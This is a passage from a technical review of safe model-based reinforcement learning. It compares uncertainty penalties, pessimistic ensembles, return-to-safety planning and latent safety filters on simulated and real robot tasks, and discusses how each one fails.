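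| Penalty weight $\kappa$ | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah cost | HalfCheetah violations | Car-Racing return | Car-Racing cost | Car-Racing violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost limit | 2330.7 | 344.0 | 78.7 | 40.3 | 202.1 | 194.3 |
| 0 | 1588.0 | 198.1 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184.0 |
| 0.1 | 1774.4 | 179.9 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149.0 |
| 1 | 1092.9 | 111.5 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
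| 10 | −36.5 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 |
| Adaptive (CAP) | 1456.3 | 144.3 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |

With $\kappa=0$, the HalfCheetah planner applied the limit to its model's predictions, yet broke it about as often as a planner with no limit. Slow plans are always available on this task, so the planner could normally have found one that met the limit. If it did, the model must have underestimated the cost by almost a quarter. Ma and colleagues don't report the predicted cost, so the planner might instead have caused the excess, for example by averaging sequences.

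A shortage of dangerous data is unlikely to explain these results. By the end of training, the unpenalised agent had spent 80 episodes above the speed limit, so it had ample data on running too fast, but its cost was still 30% above the limit. CAP's early data on Car-Racing probably also include several hundred skids, because it starts with 5,000 random steps and random driving incurs a cost of about 159 per episode. The penalty helped on both tasks, which suggests that an agent can exploit a model's errors even in situations that are well represented in the model's training data.

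CAP also learned faster than methods without a model. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian, a standard safe method, needed a million steps to reach a similar return and violated the cost limit in 108 episodes, about 11% of the total. FOCOPS, another safe method, violated the limit in about 203 episodes and ended at a cost of 160, still above the limit. On Car-Racing, FOCOPS matched CAP's return after a million steps but violated the limit in 581 episodes. PPO-Lagrangian had only slightly more violations than CAP on this task, because it learned to stay where it was.

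CAP had 93 violating episodes on Car-Racing partly because the limit was zero, so a single skid counted as a violation. Its final rate was 0.4 skids per episode, compared with 9.3 without the penalty. The two agents with larger fixed penalties had fewer violations but hardly drove.

A larger uncertainty penalty didn't always reduce violations. On Car-Racing, raising the penalty's fixed weight from 1 to 10 increased violations from 30 to 52. The way CAP handles yes-or-no costs may explain this. It adds the penalty to the cost network's raw score and labels a step unsafe if the total is above zero. If the penalty is large enough, every step in every plan is labelled unsafe, so all plans have the same cost and the planner can't use it to choose a gentle turn over a skid.

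### Uncertainty or general caution?

Ma and colleagues did not compare CAP with an agent whose penalty was equally large but unrelated to uncertainty, so their experiments do not show that accounting for uncertainty made the difference. If $u$ had the same value $u_0$ in every state, the penalty would only lower the cost limit by a fixed amount. The HalfCheetah agent without a penalty exceeded its limit by 46, so lowering that limit from 152 to 106 might have brought its cost down to about 152 without any estimate of uncertainty.

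The problem is worse on HalfCheetah because the penalty there uses the spread that each network predicts. This spread is meant to capture randomness, but HalfCheetah's simulated physics has none, so the spread probably reflects how poorly each network fits the movements it has seen. Fast movements are likely to be harder to fit, so the penalty may penalise speed a second time. It would then reduce violations even if it were a poor guide to where the model lacks data. On Car-Racing, CAP uses the variance between networks, which is closer to a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The penalty worked there too, although the adaptive weight would also have responded to skids that model error did not cause.

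### Assuming the worst of several models

A planner can also be cautious without a penalty, by judging each plan on the most pessimistic prediction from several models. Liu and colleagues' robust planner, which uses the highest cost that any network predicts at each step, had 60% to 95% fewer violations than their other two planners on all four Safety Gym tasks. On the task that was hardest for it, the robust planner had 231 violations in the first 10,000 steps, compared with 601 for the better of the other two.

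This comparison provides little evidence about the value of accounting for model uncertainty, because the other planners used the same networks and the same method of sampling trajectories but selected plans differently. Liu and colleagues explain the result with a case in which the planner is close to a hazard and most of its best candidates are unsafe. If, for example, 4 of the 12 best are safe, the robust planner discards the other 8 and draws new candidates that resemble the 4. A planner that only subtracts a penalty for predicted violations averages all 12, so most of its new candidates are also unsafe. Violations caused by poor search can therefore be mistaken for the effects of model error.

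When no candidate plan looks safe, the robust planner weights a violation $t$ steps ahead by $0.4^t$, so one at the last of its eight steps counts for less than 0.2% of an immediate one. It therefore picks plans that delay the violation, which gives it time to find a way to avoid it when it replans.

Taking the worst case across the networks helps most when the data contain a few relevant accidents. Liu and colleagues train each of five networks on 80% of the data. If the data include one fall from the ledge, each network has a 20% chance of training without it, but the chance that all five do is about 0.03%.

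As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, combine pessimism about cost with optimism about reward. Their agent, LAMBDA, works from camera images and treats the weights of its world model as uncertain. It records how the weights vary during training, fits a normal distribution to them, and draws several versions of the model from it. For a set $\mathcal P$ of plausible models, the agent's problem is

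$$\max_\pi\;\max_{f\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,f)\le d.$$

Suppose five versions of the delivery robot's model put the risk of falling from the ledge at 0, 0.002, 0.004, 0.008 and 0.03. Their average is 0.0088, so a planner that used the average would cross. LAMBDA uses the highest value, 0.03, and takes the detour. It would still value the ledge at the full reward of 10, the return under the version that predicts no falls. LAMBDA can therefore estimate risk and reward from models that contradict each other. The optimistic reward estimates encourage the agent to try unfamiliar behaviour that might earn a high reward, while the cost limit rules out any behaviour that is too dangerous under at least one sampled model.

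LAMBDA adds up the costs each model predicts over a trajectory and takes the highest total, whereas the robust planner takes the highest cost predicted by any model at each step and adds these up. If one model predicts a collision only at step 3 and another only at step 6, the robust planner counts both and LAMBDA counts one. Given the same models and no discounting, the robust planner is therefore at least as cautious.

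Like CAP, LAMBDA has a safety weight that rises when cost exceeds the limit, but LAMBDA calculates this cost from its models' predictions. If every sampled model misses a hazard, the weight falls, and only new data can correct it.

In experiments by As and colleagues, LAMBDA met the cost limit on every task in SG6, a standard set of Safety Gym tasks, and outperformed the model-based and model-free methods they compared it with. SafeDreamer later matched LAMBDA's reward at a much lower cost with a single world model, so such results don't require LAMBDA's pessimism over several models. The two agents use different world models, so the comparison doesn't show whether pessimism would have made SafeDreamer even safer.

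### A safety margin that grows with uncertainty

The most direct evidence that more distrust leads to fewer violations comes from Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*. They varied only how much weight the agent gave to uncertainty. Their method judges an action by the worst moment it could lead to, instead of by its total cost. Let $h(s,a)$ be a number that is positive when the agent breaks the safety constraint and at most zero otherwise, such as how far a robot has strayed into a hazard zone. The reachability certificate is the largest discounted value of $h$ along the future path:

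$$Q_h^\pi(s,a)=\max_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t h(s_t,a_t).$$

If this is at most zero, the agent stays safe from then on. An uncertain model predicts many possible paths, so the method learns a normal distribution for the certificate, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and requires

$$\mu(s,a)+z\,\sigma(s,a)\le 0.$$

The agent aims to be safe on about 84% of predicted paths with $z=1$ and about 98% with $z=2$. Suppose the model predicts that a robot will stay 0.3 metres clear of a hazard, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The action passes with $z=1$, because $-0.3+0.2=-0.1$, but fails with $z=2$. A second policy, the shield, aims only to minimise the left side. During training, it takes over whenever the main policy's action fails the test.

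On CarGoal, one of the Safety Gym tasks, Yu and colleagues turned the shield off and varied $z$ from $-1$, where uncertainty counts in favour of an action, to 3. Violations during training fell as $z$ rose, while the return changed only slightly. Yu and colleagues suggest that the return changed little because the model became more certain as it learned, so $\sigma$ shrank and the choice of $z$ mattered less.

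This is better evidence than a comparison between different algorithms, but it doesn't isolate model error. A larger $z$ also widens the margin around hazards, and $\sigma$ combines disagreement between the models with randomness in the predicted dynamics and in the policy's actions.

With the shield on, the method had fewer violations during training than seven other algorithms on all four tasks in the study. On one task, where a cart balances a pole, its policy did not become safe any sooner than theirs did. Yu and colleagues suspect that uncertainty matters less there because the cart's dynamics are so simple. This explanation would fit the view that such methods work by correcting for model error, since a model that is easy to learn has little error to correct.

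Without the shield, the agent trained with the uncertainty penalty still sometimes broke the constraint on CarGoal and on a task with a small flying robot. Yu and colleagues attribute these violations to an upper limit on the constraint's weight, which made the training penalty small for actions that only narrowly failed the safety test. Adding the shield largely fixed the problem.

### Requiring a way back to safety

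The methods described so far evaluate where a plan leads. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) also requires that the agent can return to safety from every step it takes. The method needs a controller already known to keep the system safe within some small region, such as one that holds a car in the centre of its lane.

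The model combines known physics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and a standard deviation for every input. From these, Koller and colleagues calculate a region $R_1$ that should contain the next state, then a region $R_2$ for the state after that, and so on. The agent may take an action only if it begins a plan of $T$ steps for which

$$R_1,\dots,R_{T-1}\subset X\quad\text{and}\quad R_T\subset X_{\text{safe}},$$

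where $X$ is the set of permitted states and $X_{\text{safe}}$ is the region in which the known controller works. If the agent can't find a new plan at the next step, it carries out the rest of the old one and then hands over to the safe controller.

Koller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system never leaves the permitted states. This is much stronger than a limit on the risk per step, because a system with an independent 1% risk at every step has a 63% chance of at least one violation in 100 steps. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, in that its error never exceeds a known multiple of the predicted standard deviation. In the experiments, the researchers set this multiple to 2 instead of the larger value that the theory can require.

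The experiments tested the method on a simulated cart that had to carry an upright pole along a rail and stop near the end without running off or dropping the pole. The comparison method, cautious model predictive control, also used a Gaussian process and limited the predicted probability of a violation, but it had no return plan or safe controller. Each version ran for 48 episodes. The task score is based on the squared distance from the goal, so lower is better.

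| Steps planned for the task | Failures, cautious control | Failures, with return plan | Task score, cautious control | Task score, with return plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 281.9 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164.3 | 661.0 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153.2 | 163.4 |

Both methods accounted for the model's uncertainty, so the difference in failures comes mainly from the return plan and the fallback. Koller and colleagues attribute the failures at 5 steps to the short horizon. At 15 steps, the cautious method often seemed unable to find any plan that met its constraints, and it had no fallback. Penalising uncertainty more heavily would not have solved either problem, and at 15 steps it could have made plans even harder to find.

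Even with no failures in 48 episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. The researchers also designed the method's safe controller using the true equations of the cart and pole, which most agents would not have.

### When caution blocks safe behaviour

Penalising uncertainty can also discourage safe actions that the model is uncertain about. On HalfCheetah, a fixed penalty weight of 1 prevented all violations but gave a return 25% below CAP's, and a weight of 10 stopped the robot from learning to run. The lower return can persist, because the penalty on an unfamiliar action never falls if the agent never tries it.

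The delivery robot example shows why a penalty can't simply separate safe ledges from dangerous ones. Suppose the robot applies the penalty $\kappa/\sqrt n$ once per crossing, with $\kappa=0.1$. A ledge then needs at least 100 recorded crossings without a fall to meet the robot's limit of 0.01. A ledge with a 5% risk of a fall per crossing has only about a 0.6% chance of reaching 100 without one, compared with 36% for 20 crossings. But a sound ledge also needs 100 crossings, and until they have been made, the robot takes the detour and loses four points of reward per trip. A smaller $\kappa$ would let the robot use the sound ledge after fewer crossings, but would also let it use a larger number of dangerous ledges.

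However, a small uncertainty penalty can improve both safety and reward. On HalfCheetah and Car-Racing, the agent with $\kappa=0.1$ had a higher return and a lower cost than the agent with no penalty. The tables give no margins of error for these figures, so the gain may be partly due to chance. The gain is still plausible, because a planner that exploits model errors can also choose plans that earn less reward than predicted, and a small penalty steers it away from them.

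An adaptive weight reduces the loss by falling when the agent stays below its limit. This works on HalfCheetah but not on tasks with a limit of zero, where the weight can never fall. LAMBDA's optimism about reward favours unfamiliar behaviour, but LAMBDA still rules out any behaviour that even one of the sampled models predicts is too dangerous, however large the reward.

Koller and colleagues avoid part of the problem by letting the agent enter uncertain states as long as it can get back to a safe region. In one experiment, their agent chose the states and actions of a simulated pendulum about which its model was least certain, provided it had a plan for returning. With one-step plans, it could barely leave the safe region and soon stopped learning anything new. Four-step plans worked best. With five steps, the predicted regions grew so large that the agent often couldn't confirm a way back,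 which slowed its early exploration.

Koller and colleagues also warn against a safety check that replaces a forbidden action with the most similar permitted one. For example, a robot at position 0 on a line might be forbidden to move left, where the largest reward lies, but free to step right to a smaller reward. The permitted action closest to moving left is to stay put, so the robot would stay at 0 forever. The researchers therefore plan for the task and for safety together, which lets the robot choose to step right. In the cart experiment, planning 15 steps ahead for the task brought the score to within 7% of the cautious method's, with no failures.

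An agent that is very cautious early on may need to stay cautious for longer, because strict limits on data collection can leave its safety predictions less accurate. This happened in the 2025 experiments by Brogat-Motte and colleagues.

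## Tests of whether uncertainty estimates detect the errors

An uncertainty penalty such as CAP's prevents violations only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the model is wrong, and with world models it sometimes isn't. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, sent a simulated car across a patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictions of the networks in an ensemble still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle. A method that compared the world model's predictions with later camera images steered the car clear of the obstacle.

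### How a latent safety filter works

This test and most others like it use latent safety filters, which check each action with a world model before the robot carries it out. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the usual design. It starts with a failure classifier $\ell$, which gives a latent state $z$ a negative number if it shows a failure, such as a toppled tower, and a positive number otherwise. Researchers train the classifier on recordings with every moment labeled safe or failed.

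The classifier alone would warn too late, because a failure can be unavoidable before it is visible. The filter therefore also has a safety value function $V$. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, it satisfies

$$V(z_t) = \min\Big\{\ell(z_t),\; \max_a V(\hat z_{t+1})\Big\},$$

where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the world model's prediction of the next latent state after action $a$. $V$ is the lowest value of $\ell$ that the robot would reach if it did everything possible to stay safe, so a negative $V$ means that failure is unavoidable. Suppose the delivery robot is on the ledge with $\ell = 0.5$. Braking leads to a state with a value of 0.3, and driving on leads to one with a value of −0.2. The value of the current state is then 0.3, because the robot can still brake.

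Learning $V$ also produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value. When the robot's ordinary policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state and looks up its value. If the value is above a small threshold $\delta$, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it follows the fallback policy. In the ledge example, with $\delta = 0.1$, the filter would make the robot brake instead of driving on.

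The value function learns entirely from trajectories that the world model generates, so a model error can affect the filter both while $V$ is being learned and when the filter predicts the result of a new action. Seo and colleagues show an example with a Dubins car, a simulated vehicle that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The training data never showed the car entering one of the two forbidden zones. When the model generated a trajectory into that zone, the car jumped to a safe position outside it. A value function trained on such trajectories would rate driving into the zone as safe.

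### Treating disagreement as danger

Seo and colleagues try to prevent this with UNISafe, a filter that counts highly uncertain predictions as failures. They train five or ten small networks, separate from the world model, to predict the next latent state as a probability distribution. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the uncertainty is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k),$$

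where $p_k$ is the prediction of network $k$. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If each predicts a different narrow distribution, their average is wide and $u$ is large. The measure therefore leaves out randomness on which the networks agree. UNISafe then replaces $\ell(z)$ with $\min\{\ell(z), \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Any prediction with an uncertainty above $\varepsilon$ now counts as a failure, and the fallback policy learns to avoid it.

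Seo and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a threshold that a known share of similar new data will fall below. This limits how often the filter raises false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often it misses errors, because the calibration never compares $u$ with the actual prediction error.

In one test with the Dubins car, the training data held 1,000 safe trajectories and none that entered the forbidden area. UNISafe correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut its accuracy on unsafe states to 43%. This test suits the method unusually well because the forbidden area was also the area without data. The filter would treat a safe area without data as equally dangerous.

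In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The training data included successes and failures. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe (known failures only) | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
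| COMBO (pessimistic values, no uncertainty estimate) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 54.8% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe, with randomness included in $u$ | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

The CAP experiments left open whether uncertainty estimates do more than make an agent generally cautious, and the comparison with COMBO helps answer this. COMBO replaced more than half of the actions but had as many failures as no filter. UNISafe replaced fewer actions and halved the failures, so its interventions were better placed, although one attempt in five still failed.

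Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, with a world model trained on 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. They caution that the model can still make a biased prediction for a familiar transition, and that a filter of this kind would accept that prediction.

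### Checking the value function against itself

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use a different warning sign. Their method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), checks whether the filter's safety estimates keep falling once the robot has acted. Let $Q(z_t,a_t)$ be the learned safety value of an action before the robot takes it. After the robot observes the next state, the filter calculates an updated value,

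$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma\min\{\ell(z_t), V(z_{t+1})\},$$

and records $\max\{Q(z_t,a_t)-R_t,\,0\}$, the amount by which the first estimate was too high. If the first estimate was 0.5 and the updated one is 0.3, the recorded error is 0.2. ACoFi uses these errors to set a safety margin $q$, chosen so that future errors exceed it only in a set share of steps. The next action must then have a value of at least $q + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\ell$, where $\varepsilon$ is here the lowest acceptable safety value. A filter whose estimates have been reliable keeps a small margin, and one that has repeatedly been too optimistic gets a larger one.

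In CarGoal, a Safety-Gymnasium task that Huriot and colleagues ran with camera images as input, a filter with a fixed threshold averaged 140 violations in 1,000 steps, while ACoFi's strictest setting averaged 20. These violations are steps on which the learned safety value was too low, not collisions, so the count misses unsafe states that the value function wrongly rates as safe. Both filters also greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached, from about six per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi's strictest setting.

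Huriot and colleagues also disturbed the speed and steering of a Dubins car at random. With both disturbances, violations averaged 3.4 steps per run for the fixed threshold and 2.4 for ACoFi. The disturbances were as likely to slow the car as to speed it up, so its average speed still matched the training data. The test therefore provides little evidence about errors that always point in the same direction.

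### A slippery patch

Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a Dubins car and then added a slippery zone, where the car always moved 1.5 times as fast as the model had learned. The car hit an obstacle when it used LatentSafe, UNISafe or ACoFi.

UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below its threshold until the collision. Cao and Bansal also mapped the uncertainty across the car's positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the slippery zone and the rest of the course. The model had plenty of data on that part of the course, but all of it was at the old speed, so the networks could all make the same outdated prediction.

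ACoFi's recorded error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. ACoFi uses the real next observation only to look up another value in $V$, which was trained on trajectories at the wrong speed. As the car approached the obstacle, the updated values even suggested that it was becoming safer. The check compares two safety estimates, so it can't reveal an error that they share.

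These results come from illustrative runs and don't include a crash rate over many trials, so they show that both warning signs can miss a dangerous error but not how often.

### Correcting for the observed error

The alternative that Cao and Bansal propose measures the world model's error directly. At each step, the filter compares the predicted latent state $\hat z_t$ with the state $z_t$ inferred from the new camera image:

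$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert.$$

It uses past errors to choose a radius $r$, and then rates the next action by the least safe state within that distance of the prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le r} V(z).$$

If predictions have been accurate, $r$ is small and the filter behaves much like LatentSafe. If they have been poor, the filter accounts for a wider range of outcomes.

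The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, the same updating rule that ACoFi uses. The rule aims for errors larger than the radius in a share $\alpha$ of steps, and adjusts a working value $\alpha_t$ after each one:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal set $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. Starting from 0.20, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ to $0.20 + 0.05(0.20-1) = 0.16$. An error within the radius would instead raise it to 0.21, so one miss has the same effect as four accurate predictions in the other direction.

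Suppose the filter has recorded 24 errors. The new radius is the error in position $\lceil 25(1-\alpha_{t+1})\rceil$ when they are sorted from smallest to largest. At $\alpha = 0.20$ this is the 20th error, and after the miss lowers $\alpha$ it is the 21st. If those errors are 0.7 and 0.9, the radius grows by 0.2. Suppose the next prediction has a safety value of 0.30, which falls by 0.2 for each unit of distance in the most dangerous direction. The worst value within the old radius is 0.16, which passes a threshold of 0.15. Within the new radius it is 0.12, so the robot switches to its fallback policy.

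Cao and Bansal cap the radius because a latent state far from the prediction may not correspond to any real situation. They calculate the cap from the errors on held-out trajectories. The filter starts each run with the radius at this cap and shrinks it as evidence accumulates that the model is accurate. In the slippery zone, the observed error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the fallback policy steered the car away from the obstacle.

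The method guarantees a limit on the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius. With the settings from the paper's robot simulation, this share is at most $0.30 + 17/T$ in a run of $T$ steps, with a probability of at least 95%. For 100 steps, the limit is 47%. The guarantee doesn't restrict where these errors occur. If the delivery robot spends 5% of its steps on the ledge, the error could exceed the radius on all of them without violating the guarantee. The proof also assumes that new trajectories resemble the held-out ones, which may be false once the filter starts changing the robot's actions.

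### A misplaced boundary despite many recorded failures

In a second simulation, a Franka Panda robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model and failure classifier on 3,000 trajectories, including 1,286 failures. The learned value function still misplaced the boundary between safe and unsafe states. In one run, LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover.

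This is important evidence that a shortage of failures in the training data is not the only cause of unsafe predictions, since 43% of the trajectories ended in failure. The data could still have a narrower gap, because the successful and failed trajectories all came from scripts, and another policy might approach the vase in a way that none of them covers. Cao and Bansal attribute the misplaced boundary to natural errors in the world model, but did not test whether the classifier or the training of the value function also contributed.

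Under the original conditions, their filter had the fewest failures of the methods they compared and a success rate similar to the others. They then made the model's predictions less accurate by changing the time each prediction covered from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, and by feeding the model camera images up to four steps old. Under these changes, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi.

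UNISafe had even fewer failures under the changed conditions, but it often didn't finish the task. Its uncertainty repeatedly crossed the threshold, the fallback policy took over each time, and the arm got stuck in unfamiliar states. Cao and Bansal suspect that contact between objects and the larger range of possible movements made the networks disagree more often than in the car test, where disagreement was too low to prevent a crash.

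Their own filter also left more tasks unfinished after the changes. It could move the arm away from the vase, but the ordinary policy had not learned to resume the task from there. An unfinished task is usually better than a broken vase, but a filter that stops the robot too often would be of little use.

### Throwing a tomato

In the hardware test, a Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and an attempt failed if the tomato landed outside. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed attempts. They then replayed recorded actions under three conditions, with 20 successful and 20 failed recordings for each. Running all 120 recordings with each of four filters gives 480 runs.

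When the recordings resembled the training data, every filter prevented many failures. In the second condition, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. UNISafe and the new filter prevented many of these failures, but LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few. The disagreement signal worked in this condition because the action itself was unlike the training data.

The third condition used camera images that were ten steps old, a delay of two-thirds of a second. The new filter still prevented many failures, twice as many as the best of the other three. In one example, UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below its threshold even though the prediction error was high. Cao and Bansal suggest that an old image can lead to a wrong prediction that still looks familiar, so the networks' outputs differ little.

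The delayed images also show that the observed error does not identify which component is at fault, since even a perfect dynamics model's predictions would differ from an old image. This may not matter for a filter that only uses the error to determine when caution is needed, but the improvement under delay is not evidence that the learned dynamics were wrong.

A replay can't show whether a filter lets a robot finish its task by other means, because the recorded actions don't adapt after the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal note that UNISafe therefore could not stall as it had in the simulation. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the others, but this was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

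### Why a latent model can be confidently wrong

Changed dynamics and delayed images come from outside the model, but Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that disagreement can also miss errors that build up within the model's own predictions. They studied the latent dynamics model behind Dreamer, the family of agents whose world models UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter use.

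The experiments covered four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. After training, Berger and colleagues selected the starting states with the lowest and highest ensemble disagreement and had the model predict 50 steps from each. To measure the error, they converted the predicted latent states into body positions and ran the same actions in the real simulator.

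From familiar starting states, the error grew steadily while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level, even though the predicted positions remained wrong. When the model received a new camera image at every step, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate, so the conversion into body positions can't explain most of the growing error.

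Berger and colleagues propose that the predictions drift towards latent states that were common in training. Once there, the networks make similar predictions about what happens next, although the real system is in a different state. Two-dimensional plots of the trajectories show this pattern, but the researchers describe the plots as observations rather than conclusive evidence. Similar drift could produce the jump out of the forbidden zone in Seo and colleagues' example. It also resembles the failures in the driving study, where a van on a collision course vanished from the generated video.

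The drift made trajectories predicted without new images systematically overestimate reward. The trained agents had spent much of their time doing the task well, so familiar states tended to be rewarding. Janner and colleagues, using short trajectories and models of the physical state, had instead found a tendency to underestimate reward. Berger and colleagues did not measure safety costs, but by the same reasoning, a model trained mostly on safe behaviour might drift towards safe states and underestimate danger, while one trained on many accidents might not.

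UNISafe is partly protected against this drift because its value function is set by the worst step in a trajectory. A single step with high disagreement counts as a failure, even if disagreement falls afterwards. This doesn't help with trajectories that start in familiar states, because their error builds up without disagreement ever becoming high.

### Where disagreement is a better guide

Some of the same researchers argue for uncertainty estimates in a position paper, *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026). They discuss models that receive a robot's physical state, such as its joint angles and speeds, instead of images. They argue that disagreement between the networks is a good indicator of error, provided the networks are flexible enough to fit the real dynamics. In their illustration, disagreement and error are both low near the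 training data and high away from it. Berger and colleagues also found that a model of this kind became unstable when it started from an unfamiliar state, and that its disagreement stayed high.

Like Zanger and colleagues, Frauenknecht and colleagues stop a simulated trajectory once its accumulated uncertainty is too high. They also stop it when any single prediction is too uncertain, and they change how the ensemble produces each prediction. The usual method picks one network at random for each step, which mixes disagreement between networks with randomness in the environment. Their method, Infoprop, combines the networks into one estimate of the real dynamics and tracks the remaining disagreement separately.

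One application is Dyna-SAuR, which trains a safety filter to avoid both failures and uncertain regions while the robot learns. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that it reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with constrained methods. In another application, a controller learned to race the Mini Wheelbot, a small robot that balances on one wheel, after 11 minutes of real driving. It substantially outperformed conventional predictive control.

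These are strong results, although the researchers are summarising their own work and the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate. Dyna-SAuR, for example, also adds a safety filter that the constrained methods lack. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that latent models behave fundamentally differently and that uncertainty in them needs more study. Their argument also concerns errors from missing data. Networks that receive joint angles instead of images could still agree on an outdated speed if all their data came from before the change.

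### The price in blocked safe actions

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe actions a filter has to block because of the latent state it uses. If an encoder maps a safe situation and a dangerous one to the same latent state, the filter has to treat them the same way.

The overlap is measured by sorting recorded transitions into cells of similar latent states and actions. It is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. Suppose the delivery robot's log has 1,000 safe transitions, and 95 of them are crossings that share a cell with five falls. The overlap is then 9.5%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of the safe transitions to block every recorded fall.

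Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. The first was the planner's own encoder, trained without safety labels. The second came from a world model that was also trained on safety labels. The third was separate from the world model and trained only on safety labels. They set each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

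| Encoder used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions near the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Trained with safety labels added | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The fourth column covers dangerous actions that would have been safe without the block. The filter with the planner's encoder accepted 15.3% of these, although it met its 2% target over all dangerous actions. The block was visible in the camera images, but the planner's encoder had discarded it. In 600 pairs of safe and dangerous scenes that differed only in the block's position, this filter always made the same decision for both scenes, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

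With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. The other two filters had fewer collisions, at 4% and 1%, partly because they often stopped the ball. The comparison comes from one maze. It also doesn't show that separate training alone made the difference, because the separate encoder had a different network design, and Mootz and colleagues used a different classifier with it in the planner runs, one that refused 19.4% of safe actions.

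They do identify a kind of error that uncertainty estimates cannot detect. An ensemble that receives the same latent state and action for two scenes must give the same disagreement for both. Cao and Bansal's observed error has a similar weakness because it is computed by comparing two latent states. If neither contains the block, the comparison can't reveal that the block is missing, at least until the ball hits it and changes direction.

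### Warnings that come too late

Cao and Bansal call their method reactive because the filter can detect a wrong prediction only after the robot has acted on it. In the car test, the slippery zone produced large errors before the car reached the obstacle, which left time to steer away. If a robot drives normally up to an edge and slips only there, the filter has no earlier errors to detect.

The adjustment also takes time. Starting from $\alpha_t = 0.20$, five misses in a row reduce $\alpha_t$ to zero and raise the radius to its maximum, which takes a third of a second on an arm that acts 15 times a second. The radius can grow sooner if the recorded errors are large, and starting each run at the maximum gives some protection in the first few steps. But after a long series of accurate predictions, the radius may be small when the robot meets a new hazard.

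Observed errors also cover only the actions the robot has taken. If the delivery robot has always crossed the ledge slowly, accurate predictions of those crossings are little evidence that the model would predict a fast one accurately. An ensemble could be more useful here, since its networks might disagree about a fast crossing before the robot tries one.

Rare random failures are even harder to detect. If the real risk of falling is 5% per crossing and the model predicts no falls, the observed error will be small on about 95 of every 100 crossings. The first large error will appear only when the agent falls.

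## Transfer experiments from model or simulator to the real system

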